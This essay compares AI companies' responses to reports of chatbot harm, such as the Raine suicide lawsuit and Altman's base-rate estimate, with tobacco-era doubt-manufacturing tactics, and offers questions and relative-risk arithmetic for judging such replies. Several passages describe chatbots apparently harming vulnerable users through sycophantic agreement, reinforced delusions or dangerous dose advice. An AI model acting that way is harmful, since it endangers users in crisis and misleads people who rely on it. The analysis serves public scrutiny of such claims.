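# How AI companies and their defenders answer reports of harm, compared with documented tactics for manufacturing doubt

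## What manufactured doubt is and how it was documented

Goldberg and Vandenberg's *The science of spin* (2021) defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda, often for profit. The best-known case is the tobacco industry, which spent decades disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Critics of AI companies think these companies are now doing the same. When researchers, plaintiffs or journalists publish a harm report (a study, lawsuit, test or news story saying that an AI product hurt people or could do so), the company and its defenders tend to reply that the harm would happen anyway, that the cases are rare, that the user was already ill or broke the rules, that the study is flawed, or that nobody should act until there is more evidence. Which of these replies are fair, which deflect, and does comparing them with the tobacco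 campaign help tell them apart?

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. In November, OpenAI replied in court that ChatGPT had not caused his death. Its lawyers wrote that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that it had directed him to help more than a hundred times. These arguments resemble the tobacco industry's, but the resemblance does not by itself show bad faith. All of them could be true, and a court can check much of what OpenAI claimed against the chat logs.

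### The tobacco campaign, 1953 to 1969

Doctors suspected that cigarettes were harmful well before the industry organised a defence. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published on smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In December 1953, Ernst Wynder and colleagues reported that painting cigarette tar on the backs of mice had produced tumours. That month the heads of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and sought help from John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton.

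According to an account on the History News Network, Hill and his colleagues considered attacking the researchers personally and giving blanket assurances that cigarettes were safe, but dismissed both as shortsighted. Advertising would not restore confidence either, because people know that advertisers are self-interested. Scientists, unlike the companies, had a reputation for being impartial, so the plan was to gain control of the science, starting with the scientists who already doubted the link with cancer.

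The companies launched the public side of the plan on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that research pointed to many possible causes of lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about the cause, that there was no proof that cigarettes were one of the causes, and that the statistics linking smoking to the disease could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life. They promised to put people's health before every other consideration in their business, and announced a new body to fund research, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Blowing Smoke*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, records that they renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking.

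A fair amount of the Frank Statement was defensible when it appeared. Even Judge Kessler (2006), who held in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* that the companies had schemed to defraud consumers, found that scientists had reached no consensus between 1953 and 1964, although the evidence grew throughout. She also found that the companies recognised this growing evidence internally while denying it in public. So the campaign started from real uncertainty, and the companies kept professing it after their own reading of the evidence had changed.

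Good research could also serve the tobacco industry. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) describes how the industry paid for studies of other potential causes of cancer, among them hormones and "nervous tension", and acknowledges that such research can be methodologically sound. The industry benefited from the choice of topic, since a study of hormones was never going to show that cigarettes cause cancer.

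Tobacco companies did not invent all of these methods, though they often get the credit. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the sugar industry set up its own research foundation in 1943, and that the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. Legg and colleagues note that the chemical industry later hired Hill & Knowlton to defend dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and that the firm arranged more than 400 media interviews in five months. The similarities between these industries can therefore be traced to people and firms who moved from one to the next, but two companies that merely use similar words may have no such connection.

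The slogan for manufactured doubt, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 memo. Its author called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" about smoking and disease in the public's mind, and a means of establishing a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces an archive record that places the memo in the collection of Brown & Williamson, the maker of Kool cigarettes, though retellings sometimes attribute it to a different company. SourceWatch names Robert Pittman, a brand marketing supervisor, as the likely author but calls this an educated guess.

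The memo is excellent evidence that the company planned to produce a controversy, but much weaker evidence that the planners knew cigarettes were deadly, though people quote its slogan as a confession. The nine-page memo proposed printing defensive text about smoking and health inside cigarette advertisements, and the company later developed such advertisements for Kool and tried them on focus groups. A neighbouring paper in the file set out the objectives, the first of which was to remove from millions of minds "the false conviction" that smoking causes lung cancer. The memo's writer hoped that a controversy would create an opening for "the real facts". The marketers may have written this cynically, or they may have believed it.

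In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of the same company, wrote an internal memo assessing the damage that the coming Surgeon General's report might do. PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* presents it as proof that top tobacco executives knew about the dangers of smoking by the early 1960s. The case depends on both the 1963 memo, which shows what the executives knew, and the 1969 document, which shows what the company meant to do about public opinion.

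Outsiders can read these papers because of a theft and a legal settlement. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of Brown & Williamson's law firms, took copies of confidential files, and in 1994 someone using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The company sued to remove the papers from the university's library and lost, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library. Glantz and colleagues introduced the first studies of the papers in *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995). Millions more documents followed in 1998 under the settlement between the companies and the attorneys general of 46 states, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (2016). The UCSF archive now holds 14 million documents.

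### How researchers compiled the playbooks

With so many documents available, and with litigation and journalism exposing other industries too, researchers began to sort the tactics into catalogues, or playbooks. Two from 2021 are the most useful for comparison with AI companies.

Goldberg and Vandenberg, who work in public health at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, used five cases that they had already reviewed in *Distract, delay, disrupt* (2019):

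- the tobacco industry;
- the coal industry, over black lung disease in miners;
- the sugar industry, over heart and metabolic disease;
- Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine;
- the Marshall Institute, a think tank of Cold War physicists, with associated scientists who played down global warming.

The researchers first searched the tobacco documents for actions that showed an attempt to falsify information or undermine facts, and they named and defined each kind. They then did the same for the other four cases, adding tactics and widening definitions as they went, and ended with 28 tactics. Five appeared in every case: attacking study design, gaining support from reputable individuals, misrepresenting data, using hyperbolic or absolutist language, and influencing government or laws.

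Goldberg and Vandenberg infer that these five tactics are the most effective and the strongest indication that an industry's doubt is manufactured. A careful reader might want more evidence for both inferences, because all five organisations in the study were already notorious for deceiving people. The study included no company that had faced a false accusation and defended itself honestly. Such a company would also criticise the design of the research behind the accusation, look for respected experts to back it and lobby the government. Of the five tactics, only misrepresenting data is damning in itself.

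They also distinguish doubt manufacturers, who alter the information, from doubt perpetuators, who pass it on, knowingly or not, and may be journalists, bloggers or ordinary citizens. This distinction matters for AI because many of the people who defend the companies in public do not work for them. If these defenders repeat a bad argument in good faith, the argument is still bad, but they have not manufactured doubt.

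Legg and colleagues, at the University of Bath, ran a modified scoping review, a way of mapping a large and varied literature, instead of starting with a fixed set of cases. They included 68 sources: 17 from databases, 18 from other works' bibliographies, 27 from experts' recommendations and 6 from automatic alerts. Starting from six categories in an earlier paper by White and Bero, they coded the sources line by line and added categories as new strategies appeared. They identified 5 broad "macro" strategies, divided into 19 "meso" and 64 "micro" ones, across eight sectors: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, extractive industries, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco.

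In four of their five macro strategies, a company influences how researchers conduct and publish a study, how others interpret it, whom it reaches, and how policymakers use it. In the fifth, which runs alongside the others, the company works to make itself look trustworthy. Goldberg and Vandenberg's list has a simpler structure and is easier to compare with a single press statement. The eight tactics below, which keep their numbering, come closest to AI companies' replies.

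| No. | Tactic | What it consists of | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack study design | Stressing flaws, such as bias or a small sample, that barely affect the result | All five |
| 4 | Suppress incriminating information | Hiding information that contradicts the favoured account | Tobacco, coal, sugar, Syngenta |
| 9 | Blame other causes | Finding a related, alternative cause for the harm | Tobacco, coal, sugar, Marshall Institute |
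| 11 | Define how to measure | Setting rules for "proper" measurement while undermining the rules that critics used | Tobacco, coal, sugar, Syngenta |
| 13 | Pose as a defender of health or truth | Presenting the company's goals as health-conscious or truth-seeking | Tobacco, sugar, Syngenta, Marshall Institute |
| 18 | Normalize negative outcomes | Making harm seem unimportant or inevitable | Tobacco, coal, Marshall Institute |
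| 22 | Attack opponents | Undermining critics' professional or personal reputations | Syngenta, Marshall Institute |
| 24 | Inappropriately question causality | Arguing that correlation is not causation despite strong evidence | Tobacco |

Some of these tactics are ugly in any setting. Legg and colleagues cite an episode in which Philip Morris, unhappy with a scientist's results on nicotine addiction in rats, ordered him to close his laboratory, kill the animals and never try to publish. This is an example of tactic 4, which has no innocent version. Lead companies used tactic 22 in its crudest form when they called an academic who studied lead poisoning in children an "anti-lead fanatic".

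Other tactics are harder to apply because their definitions require a judgment about the science. Criticism of a study counts as tactic 1 only if the flaws have minimal effects on the outcome. Questioning causality counts as tactic 24 only if the evidence of causation is already strong. The Frank Statement blamed other causes and posed as a defender of health, so tactics 9 and 13 fit well enough, but whether 24 fits depends on how strong one thinks the case against cigarettes was in January 1954. One has to settle the science, at least roughly, before using the label, so using the label to settle the science is circular.

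### Limits of the catalogues

Goldberg and Vandenberg say they chose their cases because others had already documented them well, and that they did not conduct a systematic literature review. They relied heavily on other writers' accounts, and say their judgement of whether an act was wilful deceit depended on how they interpreted those writers' phrasing. They warn that some of the tactics have legitimate uses and that a logical fallacy does not prove intent to deceive. They also warn against giving the 28 tactics equal weight, because suppressing information is far stronger evidence than hosting a conference. They add that it would be hard to build a case for manufactured doubt without the internal documents that lawsuits bring out.

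One of their caveats is a little lopsided. Their examples of innocent use are public health advocates who exaggerate when the evidence is strong and environmental campaigners who hold one-sided conferences without meaning to mislead. Those allowances are reasonable, but the same one has to apply to a company that exaggerates in its own defence, at least until there is evidence about what its staff knew.

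The Bath catalogue has different limits. Legg and colleagues looked for sources that would fill gaps in their scheme, and aimed to continue until they found no new strategies, not to collect every relevant work. One author did the initial coding and another checked a fifth of the papers. The team found all 19 meso strategies in tobacco but only 10 in gambling. They caution against taking this as evidence that the industries behaved differently, because lawsuits have opened tobacco companies' files but not gambling companies'.

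The two catalogues differ even on tobacco. Goldberg and Vandenberg list no attacks on opponents by tobacco companies, while Legg and colleagues record the industry monitoring and attacking scientists. Hill may have advised against personal attacks in 1953, but the companies did not necessarily follow his advice for the next half century. A blank in either catalogue means only that the researchers found no example in the material they used.

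Two of the most common replies to AI harm reports have no entry of their own in either catalogue. One is the comparison with a base rate, meaning how often the same outcome occurs among people who do not use the product. The other is rare-case framing, in which a company describes the reported harm as an edge case or a tiny share of all use. Tactic 18 is the closest match for both. A company that divided by a total chosen to make the harm look rare might also be misrepresenting data, which is tactic 3. Legg and colleagues describe a tobacco campaign to disregard evidence unless it showed at least a doubling of risk, but that campaign was about how strong the evidence had to be, not how few cases there were.

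So anyone who says that AI companies took these two replies from the playbook has to argue that the replies match it. Some history supports that argument. The Frank Statement's line about other aspects of modern life at least resembles the base-rate argument, and Smith and McDaniel cite a 2007 paper by Smith on tobacco companies' efforts to minimise risk, whose title begins "It's interesting how few people die from smoking". But epidemiologists also routinely ask how many people a product harms and how many would have been harmed without it, and they could not have shown that cigarettes were harmful without asking those questions.

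## How to tell a fair objection from a deflection

Scientists often end a paper by saying that more research is needed, and usually they mean it. Tobacco companies also called for more research, while disputing the research that already existed. An honest scientist and a doubt manufacturer can say exactly the same sentence, so the sentence alone can't tell you which of them is speaking. Yet the simplest case against AI companies depends on such similarities. Set out in full, it goes like this:

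1. Tobacco companies replied to evidence of harm with certain arguments.
2. They used those arguments to manufacture doubt.
3. AI companies now reply to evidence of harm with the same arguments.
4. So AI companies are manufacturing doubt.

Using the same arguments as doubt manufacturers doesn't prove that someone is manufacturing doubt, because other people use those arguments too. People ask for more research because a study had twenty participants, because two laboratories disagree, or because acting on a wrong result would hurt someone. Critics of AI companies also ask for more research.

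When a company's response resembles a tactic for manufacturing doubt, bad faith becomes more probable, but how much more depends on how often honest companies respond the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that nine in ten companies that manufacture doubt ask for more research, and that eight in ten honest companies facing a harm report do too. A request for more research then multiplies the odds of bad faith by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who thought bad faith was 25% likely should now think it about 27% likely. Suppose also that half of the companies that manufacture doubt hide damaging results, but only one honest company in fifty does. Finding hidden results then multiplies the odds by 25, which raises the same 25% to 89%.

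The playbooks help with only half of this calculation, because they record the tactics companies have used to manufacture doubt but not how often honest companies use the same tactics. Goldberg and Vandenberg suggest that several different tactics are stronger evidence than one, but this is true only if honest companies are less likely to combine them.

Some critics treat a company's bad motives as proof that its claims are false. This is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by its source instead of the evidence for it. The sugar industry drew attention away from sugar by paying for research that blamed fat for heart disease. But de Melo-Martín (2023) points out in *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* that the findings about fat were arguably sound. A suspicious motive is a good reason to look for mistakes in a claim, but critics still have to find one before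 they can call the claim false.

### The cost of being wrong

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, offered $10,000 to scientists who could provide results contradicting the fourth assessment report of the UN's climate panel. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, ask what was wrong with this offer. Wanting a particular result can't fully explain the problem, because scientists working within an established theory often set out to get one. Nor can wanting money or fame, since these also drive good research. They find it plausible that research does damage when its backers care only about politics or profit, but such motives are very hard to prove, and some climate sceptics sincerely believe what they say.

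One approach uses inductive risk, which is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence to accept that a drug has no serious side effects than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

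The people harmed by a mistake are often not the people who made it. If scientists wrongly conclude that a chemical is harmful, its makers lose money, which Biddle and Leuschner call a producer risk. If they wrongly conclude that it is safe, the people exposed to it fall ill, which is a public risk. Researchers can trade one risk for the other through technical choices that few outsiders would notice. In one comparison of studies of low doses of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, 90% of the government-funded studies found a link with ill health and none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although the chemical's toxicity is associated with its similarity to oestrogen. This broke toxicologists' rule that test animals should respond to the kind of substance being tested.

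Biddle and Leuschner propose that dissent from a hypothesis holds back knowledge when four conditions are all met:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenting research protects producers from mistakes by exposing the public to more of them.
4. The people who would pay for one kind of mistake are mostly not those who would pay for the other.

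Biddle and Leuschner argue that the consequences for health or money affect whether dissent holds back knowledge, because powerful people promote bad research when they stand to gain from it, and scientists then have to keep answering it. In 2005 Joe Barton, a congressman who supported the fossil fuel industry, sent the climate scientist Michael Mann a letter demanding his funding sources, computer code and research history. Barton drew on a newspaper article about a flawed critique of Mann's work. Mann had to find legal advice and lost research time. An attack on Einstein's account of simultaneity that used equally poor methods would waste very little of anyone's time, because no industry would benefit from publicising it.

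Three of the conditions are fairly easy to apply to an AI company that disputes a harm report. If the company wrongly denies that its chatbot endangers people in a crisis, some of those people may die, whereas a false alarm mostly hurts the company. The condition about standards is much harder to apply. Toxicologists could point to a rule about rats, but researchers who study how chatbots affect people have had only a few years to agree on rules, so a company may be able to choose a convenient method without breaking any rule.

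### Can anyone apply such a test?

*The Fight Against Doubt* (de Melo-Martín and Intemann, 2018) argues that none of the proposed tests reliably separates harmful dissent from useful dissent. *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (Miller, 2021) recounts their main objections to Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, do great damage, but their views threaten drug companies' profits, so they are not protecting producers at the public's expense. Miller rightly replies that this doesn't refute the conditions, which were meant to be sufficient, not necessary. These cases do show that the test misses important kinds of harmful dissent.

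Their objection about standards is more troubling for anyone judging AI companies. Two groups may accept the same rule but disagree about who broke it, as when one discards as noise what the other considers a signal. Simpler tests do no better. Furman's review of *The Fight against Doubt* explains that a rule against listening to people with a financial stake would also exclude defenders of mainstream science. Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccines, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, a former chair of the UN's climate panel, has investments in alternative energy.

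A test for bad faith would also come too late. De Melo-Martín notes that the public learned what the tobacco, oil and drug companies had intended many years after the research, when much of the harm was done. She worries too that if funders and journals used an unreliable test to ban suspect research, they would lose some valid work, and outsiders who challenge accepted methods would probably be hurt most.

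The dispute over treating Lyme disease is a current example. The mainstream view is that doctors should not give long courses of antibiotics to patients whose symptoms persist after treatment, because several randomised trials found no benefit and the drugs can have serious side effects. Prominent experts have called the opposing view "antiscientific, baseless and unethical". But Elliott, in *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments* (2024), finds that the dissenters have some reasonable complaints. Each trial tested a single antibiotic, some enrolled patients who had already taken a lot of antibiotics, and some did find improvements in fatigue. The dissenters could still be wrong about the treatment, but silencing them would also suppress these complaints.

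Miller would condemn a dissenting view if it meets any one of three conditions: an illegitimate political process produced it, it distributes inductive risks unjustly, or its supporters use thresholds of evidence outside a workable range. But Miller leaves it to ethicists and political debate to decide which processes are legitimate and which distributions are just, and a company and its critics are most likely to disagree on those questions. Le Bihan and Amadi (2017), in *On epistemically detrimental dissent*, argue that dissent damages knowledge through skewed science combined with effective publicity, and that severe consequences and agendas other than the pursuit of knowledge are neither necessary nor sufficient for that damage.

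The most practical test, from Carrier's *Identifying agnotological ploys* (2018), is to compare the conclusion a study's design can support with the conclusion people draw from it. Miller gives the example of two experiments on corn genetically modified to kill rootworms. In the first, nearly all the ladybirds that ate the corn were dead after eight days. In the later one, a researcher employed by the industry stopped recording after seven days and declared the corn safe for ladybirds. A seven-day experiment can show that ladybirds survive for seven days, but not that the corn is safe for them, and readers can see this without knowing the researcher's motives.

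Other philosophers think that motives are still worth investigating. Girel, in *What exactly is presupposed by agnotology?* (2023), argues that the usual objections to considering intentions are not decisive, and that a theory of manufactured ignorance would be seriously incomplete if it ignored intentions. De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, agrees that intent is hard to prove but points out that internal documents have sometimes proved it beyond doubt. Nash, in *In defense of "targeting" some dissent about science*, argues that leaving bad dissent alone also has dangers, so targeting it is sometimes the best option.

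Much of this debate is about whether scientists should ignore, discredit or ban a dissenting view. Someone reading a company's reply to a harm report has the easier job of deciding how far to believe it and what to check next. De Melo-Martín herself accepts that an imperfect test is good enough for deciding what to scrutinise, because scrutinising sound research does little damage.

### Five questions

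For that job, five questions are enough to be getting on with. They apply to any argument about a reported harm, whoever makes it:

1. Is the factual claim true?
2. Does it bear on the harm alleged?
3. Would the speaker accept the same standard for evidence of benefit?
4. Does the speaker release or withhold the data that would settle it?
5. Does it match what the speaker says in private?

Asking first whether an objection is true guards against the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source. If a company says it directed a user to a crisis line, its profits have no effect on whether it did.

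A true claim can still be irrelevant, as the tobacco industry's research on hormones was even when it was sound. A claim is relevant to a harm if it should change your mind about whether the harm is real, how large it is or who could prevent it. A claim that gives you no reason to change your mind about any of these, and only makes people less worried, is a deflection.

The question about standards comes from inductive risk. A company that dismisses a dozen reports of harm as anecdotes while advertising a dozen stories from grateful customers is holding evidence of harm to a stricter standard than evidence of benefit. Rudner's argument does permit different standards where mistakes have different consequences, but if a product might kill people, that is normally a reason to take precautions on weaker evidence than one would want for an advertisement. The tobacco campaign aimed to have any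 relative risk below 2 (less than double the rate among people who were not exposed) treated as a possible artefact. Girel notes that if epidemiologists had agreed, they would have dismissed passive smoking as a concern. A good way to test such a rule is to ask whether its supporters would give up a claimed benefit that fell below the same line.

The question about data matters a great deal for AI because the company usually has the conversations, and outsiders see only what users, courts or the company release. A company can have honest reasons to withhold them. People tell chatbots very private things, and it would be wrong to publish their conversations to win an argument. But privacy doesn't usually prevent a company from publishing totals, explaining how it counted, or letting outside researchers check a sample in confidence. If it refuses all of these, its figures deserve much less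 trust.

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company's private statements match its public ones until a court case or a whistleblower makes internal documents public. Until then the answer is unknown, and that should not count against anyone. Even with documents, one employee's worried email does not establish what the company as a whole believed.

Whether an argument is good depends only on the answers to the questions about truth and relevance. The answers to the other three help you judge whether to trust the speaker, which matters most when you can't check the facts yourself. To call an objection manufactured doubt, you need to show both that it misrepresents the facts and that the speaker did this deliberately.

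### An example: "these cases are rare"

In a hypothetical case, a newspaper finds twelve people to whom a chatbot gave dangerous advice about medicine doses, and reports that the chatbot often gets doses wrong. The company replies, "These cases are rare." The two invented scenarios below show what might explain that reply.

| Question | Fair objection | Deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true? | Yes. Outside pharmacists read a random sample of 20,000 conversations about doses and found 4 dangerous answers, or 1 in 5,000. | Only in a narrow sense. The company divided the 12 reported cases by a billion messages, but 12 is just the number that the journalists found. |
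| Does it bear on the harm? | Yes. The newspaper said that the chatbot often gets doses wrong, and the sample measures how often it does. | No. Nearly all of the billion messages were about other subjects, such as recipes and homework. |
| Same standard for benefit? | Yes. The company uses the same kind of sample to support its claim that the chatbot catches dangerous combinations of drugs. | No. It advertises the chatbot's health benefits on the strength of 30 letters from customers. |
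| Does it release the data? | Yes. It publishes the counts and the method, and lets other researchers repeat the check. | No. It has counted the dangerous answers but won't release even the total. |
| Does it match what staff say in private? | Yes. Internal reports give the same rate. | No. An internal report, which the executives discussed before they replied, puts the rate at 1 in 50 conversations about doses. |

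The company on the left has fairly answered the claim that dangerous answers are common, but its reply to the newspaper is a poor response to the claim that it should prevent them. With only four cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 2,000, allowing for chance. Even at 1 in 5,000, a million conversations about doses each week would produce 200 dangerous answers, so the company still has a problem to fix.

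A reader could tell that the company on the right was deflecting without seeing the internal report, just by asking what number the company divided by. The report adds that the executives knew of a much worse figure and chose a misleading one, which turns the deflection into manufactured doubt.

Real cases will often be mixed. A company might measure the right thing but refuse to let anyone check the measurement, and there might be no public record of what its staff think. It is then sensible to treat the claim as relevant but unverified, and to ask for the data.

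### The same questions for critics

Critics can also exaggerate, and they can mistreat allies who say so. Michael Siegel, a tobacco researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, objected when anti-smoking groups made what he considered inaccurate scientific claims about secondhand smoke. In *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects of secondhand smoke exposure?*, he says other advocates called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money, and expelled him from a mailing list. If he was right about the science, they attacked someone who was correcting their errors because his objections sounded like the tobacco industry's. *On allegations of invasive species denialism* (2019) warns that false accusations of denial can further erode public trust in science.

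Suppose a campaigner says that chatbots are causing an epidemic of suicides. A few terrible cases can show that a chatbot failed particular people, but the claim of an epidemic needs evidence about rates. If the campaigner counts a grieving family's story as evidence of harm, they should also count a user's story of being talked out of suicide as evidence of benefit. A lawyer who has a full transcript and releases only the worst page is withholding data, though privacy or a court order may justify this. A campaign group should not tell the public that the matter is settled if its own researchers privately think the evidence is weak.

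Critics also sometimes attack a straw man, an argument that nobody made. For example, a company that says a harm is rare hasn't claimed that it never happens, so one more case doesn't refute the company's claim. Critics would have to show that the company counted the wrong thing or that the rate is higher than it said. This often requires records that only the company has, so critics can fairly say that they don't know the rate and ask the company to publish it.

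## Comparing reported harm with how often it happens anyway

More than a billion people use chatbots. In any group that large, many people would become psychotic or kill themselves this year even if chatbots had no effect. So when a newspaper reports that some people who became psychotic or killed themselves were heavy users of ChatGPT, a defender can fairly ask how many such cases we should have expected anyway. The answer depends on the rate of psychosis or suicide among people who don't use chatbots.

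*Stories of AI turning users delusional don't make sense* (Masley, 2025) responds to journalists' reports that thousands of people had come to believe ChatGPT was God. Masley, who identifies as a critic of AI, used estimates of how many people have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder and how many of those have religious delusions. These implied that about 1 person in 444 is highly prone to such delusions, or about 2.25 million of a billion weekly users. Masley assumed that 10,000 users, or 1 in 100,000, believed a chatbot was God, and concluded that this number was neither surprising nor worth writing articles about.

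OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a similar point. It says that emotional distress is "universally present in human societies", so some conversations will involve it as more people use ChatGPT.

Masley admits that the numbers are very rough guesses, but even accurate ones wouldn't show whether chatbots made a difference. The 2.25 million are people who are prone to religious delusions, and we'd need to know how many of them would have developed a new delusion in the same few months without a chatbot. If 10,000 would have, the reports are unremarkable, but if only 2,000 would have, chatbots may have harmed thousands of people. Masley's calculation shows that there are enough vulnerable users to account for the reports, but vulnerable people are also the ones a harmful product would be most likely to hurt. In Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not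 be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, compares chatbots to cigarettes, which don't give every smoker lung cancer but do raise the risk.

Masley has a stronger argument about why the reports multiplied in April and May 2025. ChatGPT's user base had roughly doubled around that time, and twice as many users should produce twice as many cases even if the risk to each user stays the same. A rising count therefore doesn't prove that the danger is rising. But a chatbot that had become more willing to agree with its users could also have produced more cases. Choosing between these explanations would require counting cases per user.

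### Expected cases and relative risk

The number of cases to expect if a product has no effect is:

expected cases = users × base rate × time

Suppose 30 in every 100,000 people develop a certain illness each year, and a chatbot has 1 million users who are otherwise like everyone else. We should expect 1,000,000 × 30/100,000 = 300 users to fall ill in one year.

To describe the chatbot's effect, we need the relative risk (RR), which is the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable people who don't use it. An RR of 1 means that users fall ill exactly as often as non-users. If the RR is above 1, then:

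extra cases = expected cases × (RR − 1)

share of users' cases due to the chatbot = (RR − 1)/RR

If the chatbot raises the risk by a fifth, the RR is 1.2, and 360 users fall ill instead of 300. The chatbot is responsible for the extra 60, which is a sixth of the 360. Other values of RR give these results for the same million users:

| Relative risk | Cases a year | Extra cases | Share due to the chatbot |
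|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 360 | 60 | 17% |
| 2.0 | 600 | 300 | 50% |
| 10.0 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 90% |

Suppose journalists find 20 users who fell ill after talking to the chatbot for hours a day. They could have found these 20 whether the RR was 1.2 or 1.0, since even at 1.0 there would have been 300 to choose from. The families can't easily tell whether the chatbot caused the illness either, because at an RR of 1.2, five in six of them would have faced the same illness without it.

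Even a complete count might not show whether the chatbot causes harm. If the true base rate were 36 per 100,000, slightly higher than we had estimated, we would expect all 360 cases even if the chatbot were harmless. By the usual formula for comparing two rates, a study would need to follow about 1.4 million users and 1.4 million similar non-users for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting an RR of 1.2. Detecting an RR of 2 would take about 80,000 people in each group.

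The base rate is a good answer to the argument that a product must cause cases because some of its users have them, but it doesn't show that the product is safe. The same 20 stories could appear whether there were no extra cases or 60. If the chatbot had a billion users instead of a million, an RR of 1.2 would mean 60,000 extra cases a year, and the news stories might look much the same.

The tobacco industry once took advantage of a similar confusion. In June 1986 *The Times* of London reported a study of passive smoking under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger", and told readers that it had involved over 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986), in *Passive smoking*, pointed out that the study had data on only 47 married non-smokers with lung cancer. It estimated a relative risk of about 1.1, with a plausible range of 0.5 to 2.4, so it could neither demonstrate an effect nor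 rule out a substantial risk. The industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was exploiting the report within three days.

The RR measures a net effect, which matters a lot for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot makes 60 people ill who would otherwise have been fine, and keeps 60 others well who would otherwise have fallen ill. The total stays at 300 and the RR is 1, although the chatbot has harmed 60 people. A company could fairly cite that RR to show that its product had not increased the total, but not to show that the product had hurt nobody, or that the company shouldn't try to prevent the 60 harms while keeping the 60 benefits.

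### Altman's 1,500 people a week

In an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman used the overall suicide rate to estimate how many people who talk to ChatGPT die by suicide each week. According to The Singju Post's transcript (2025), he said that 15,000 people a week kill themselves and that about 10% of the world talks to ChatGPT, so "like 1500 people a week" talk to it and still kill themselves, "assuming this is right".

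His starting figure was a little high, but close enough for mental arithmetic in an interview. Fortune (2025) cites the World Health Organization's estimate of about 720,000 suicides a year, which is roughly 13,800 a week, and a tenth of that is 1,380.

Altman's use of the 10% depends on a shakier assumption, that ChatGPT's users kill themselves at the same rate as everyone else in the world. Small children almost never die by suicide and rarely use ChatGPT, which would make the rate among users higher than the world average. Users are also concentrated in some countries, and suicide rates differ between countries. The 1,500 is the number of deaths to expect if users are typical and ChatGPT has no effect, since nobody in the interview had counted deaths among users.

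Altman added that these people "probably talked about it" with ChatGPT, which doesn't follow from the arithmetic. Many people use ChatGPT for homework or recipes and never mention how they feel. The press combined the two claims. ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned* reported that as many as 1,500 people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Critics who repeat this as a finding about ChatGPT mistake a number calculated by multiplication for a count of actual cases.

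Altman gave the number when Carlson asked what kept him awake, not to defend his company. He went on to say "We probably didn't save their lives" and that ChatGPT could perhaps have said something better or been more proactive. He had noticed what people who appeal to base rates often miss, that ChatGPT may have been able to prevent some of these deaths even if it caused none of them. The base rate is irrelevant to whether OpenAI should have tried harder.

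At this scale, even a small effect would matter. At 1,380 a week, about 72,000 users would die by suicide each year if ChatGPT made no difference. Raising the risk by 1% would cause about 720 extra deaths a year, and lowering it by 1% would prevent as many. We could not tell from any number of news stories or lawsuits whether ChatGPT raises the risk, lowers it or makes no difference.

We couldn't learn this from collections of happier stories either. Earlier in the same interview, Altman said that one of the most gratifying parts of his job was hearing about all the lives ChatGPT had saved. Some of these stories are probably true. But most people who think about suicide don't go on to kill themselves, so among hundreds of millions of users, many will have felt suicidal, talked to ChatGPT and survived, whatever it said to them. Anyone who uses base rates to discount reports of harm has to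 discount reports of lives saved in the same way.

### Alexander's survey of chatbot psychosis

In August 2025 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to measure how common "AI psychosis" is by surveying readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. His post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* explains that he didn't tell readers the subject when he asked them to take the survey, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to answer. The main question was whether they or any of their family, co-workers or 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of the 4,156 people who responded, about 1.7% said yes.

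To turn this into a rate, Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends:

4,156 readers × 150 people = 623,400 people

77 reported cases / 623,400 people ≈ 1 in 8,000

Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

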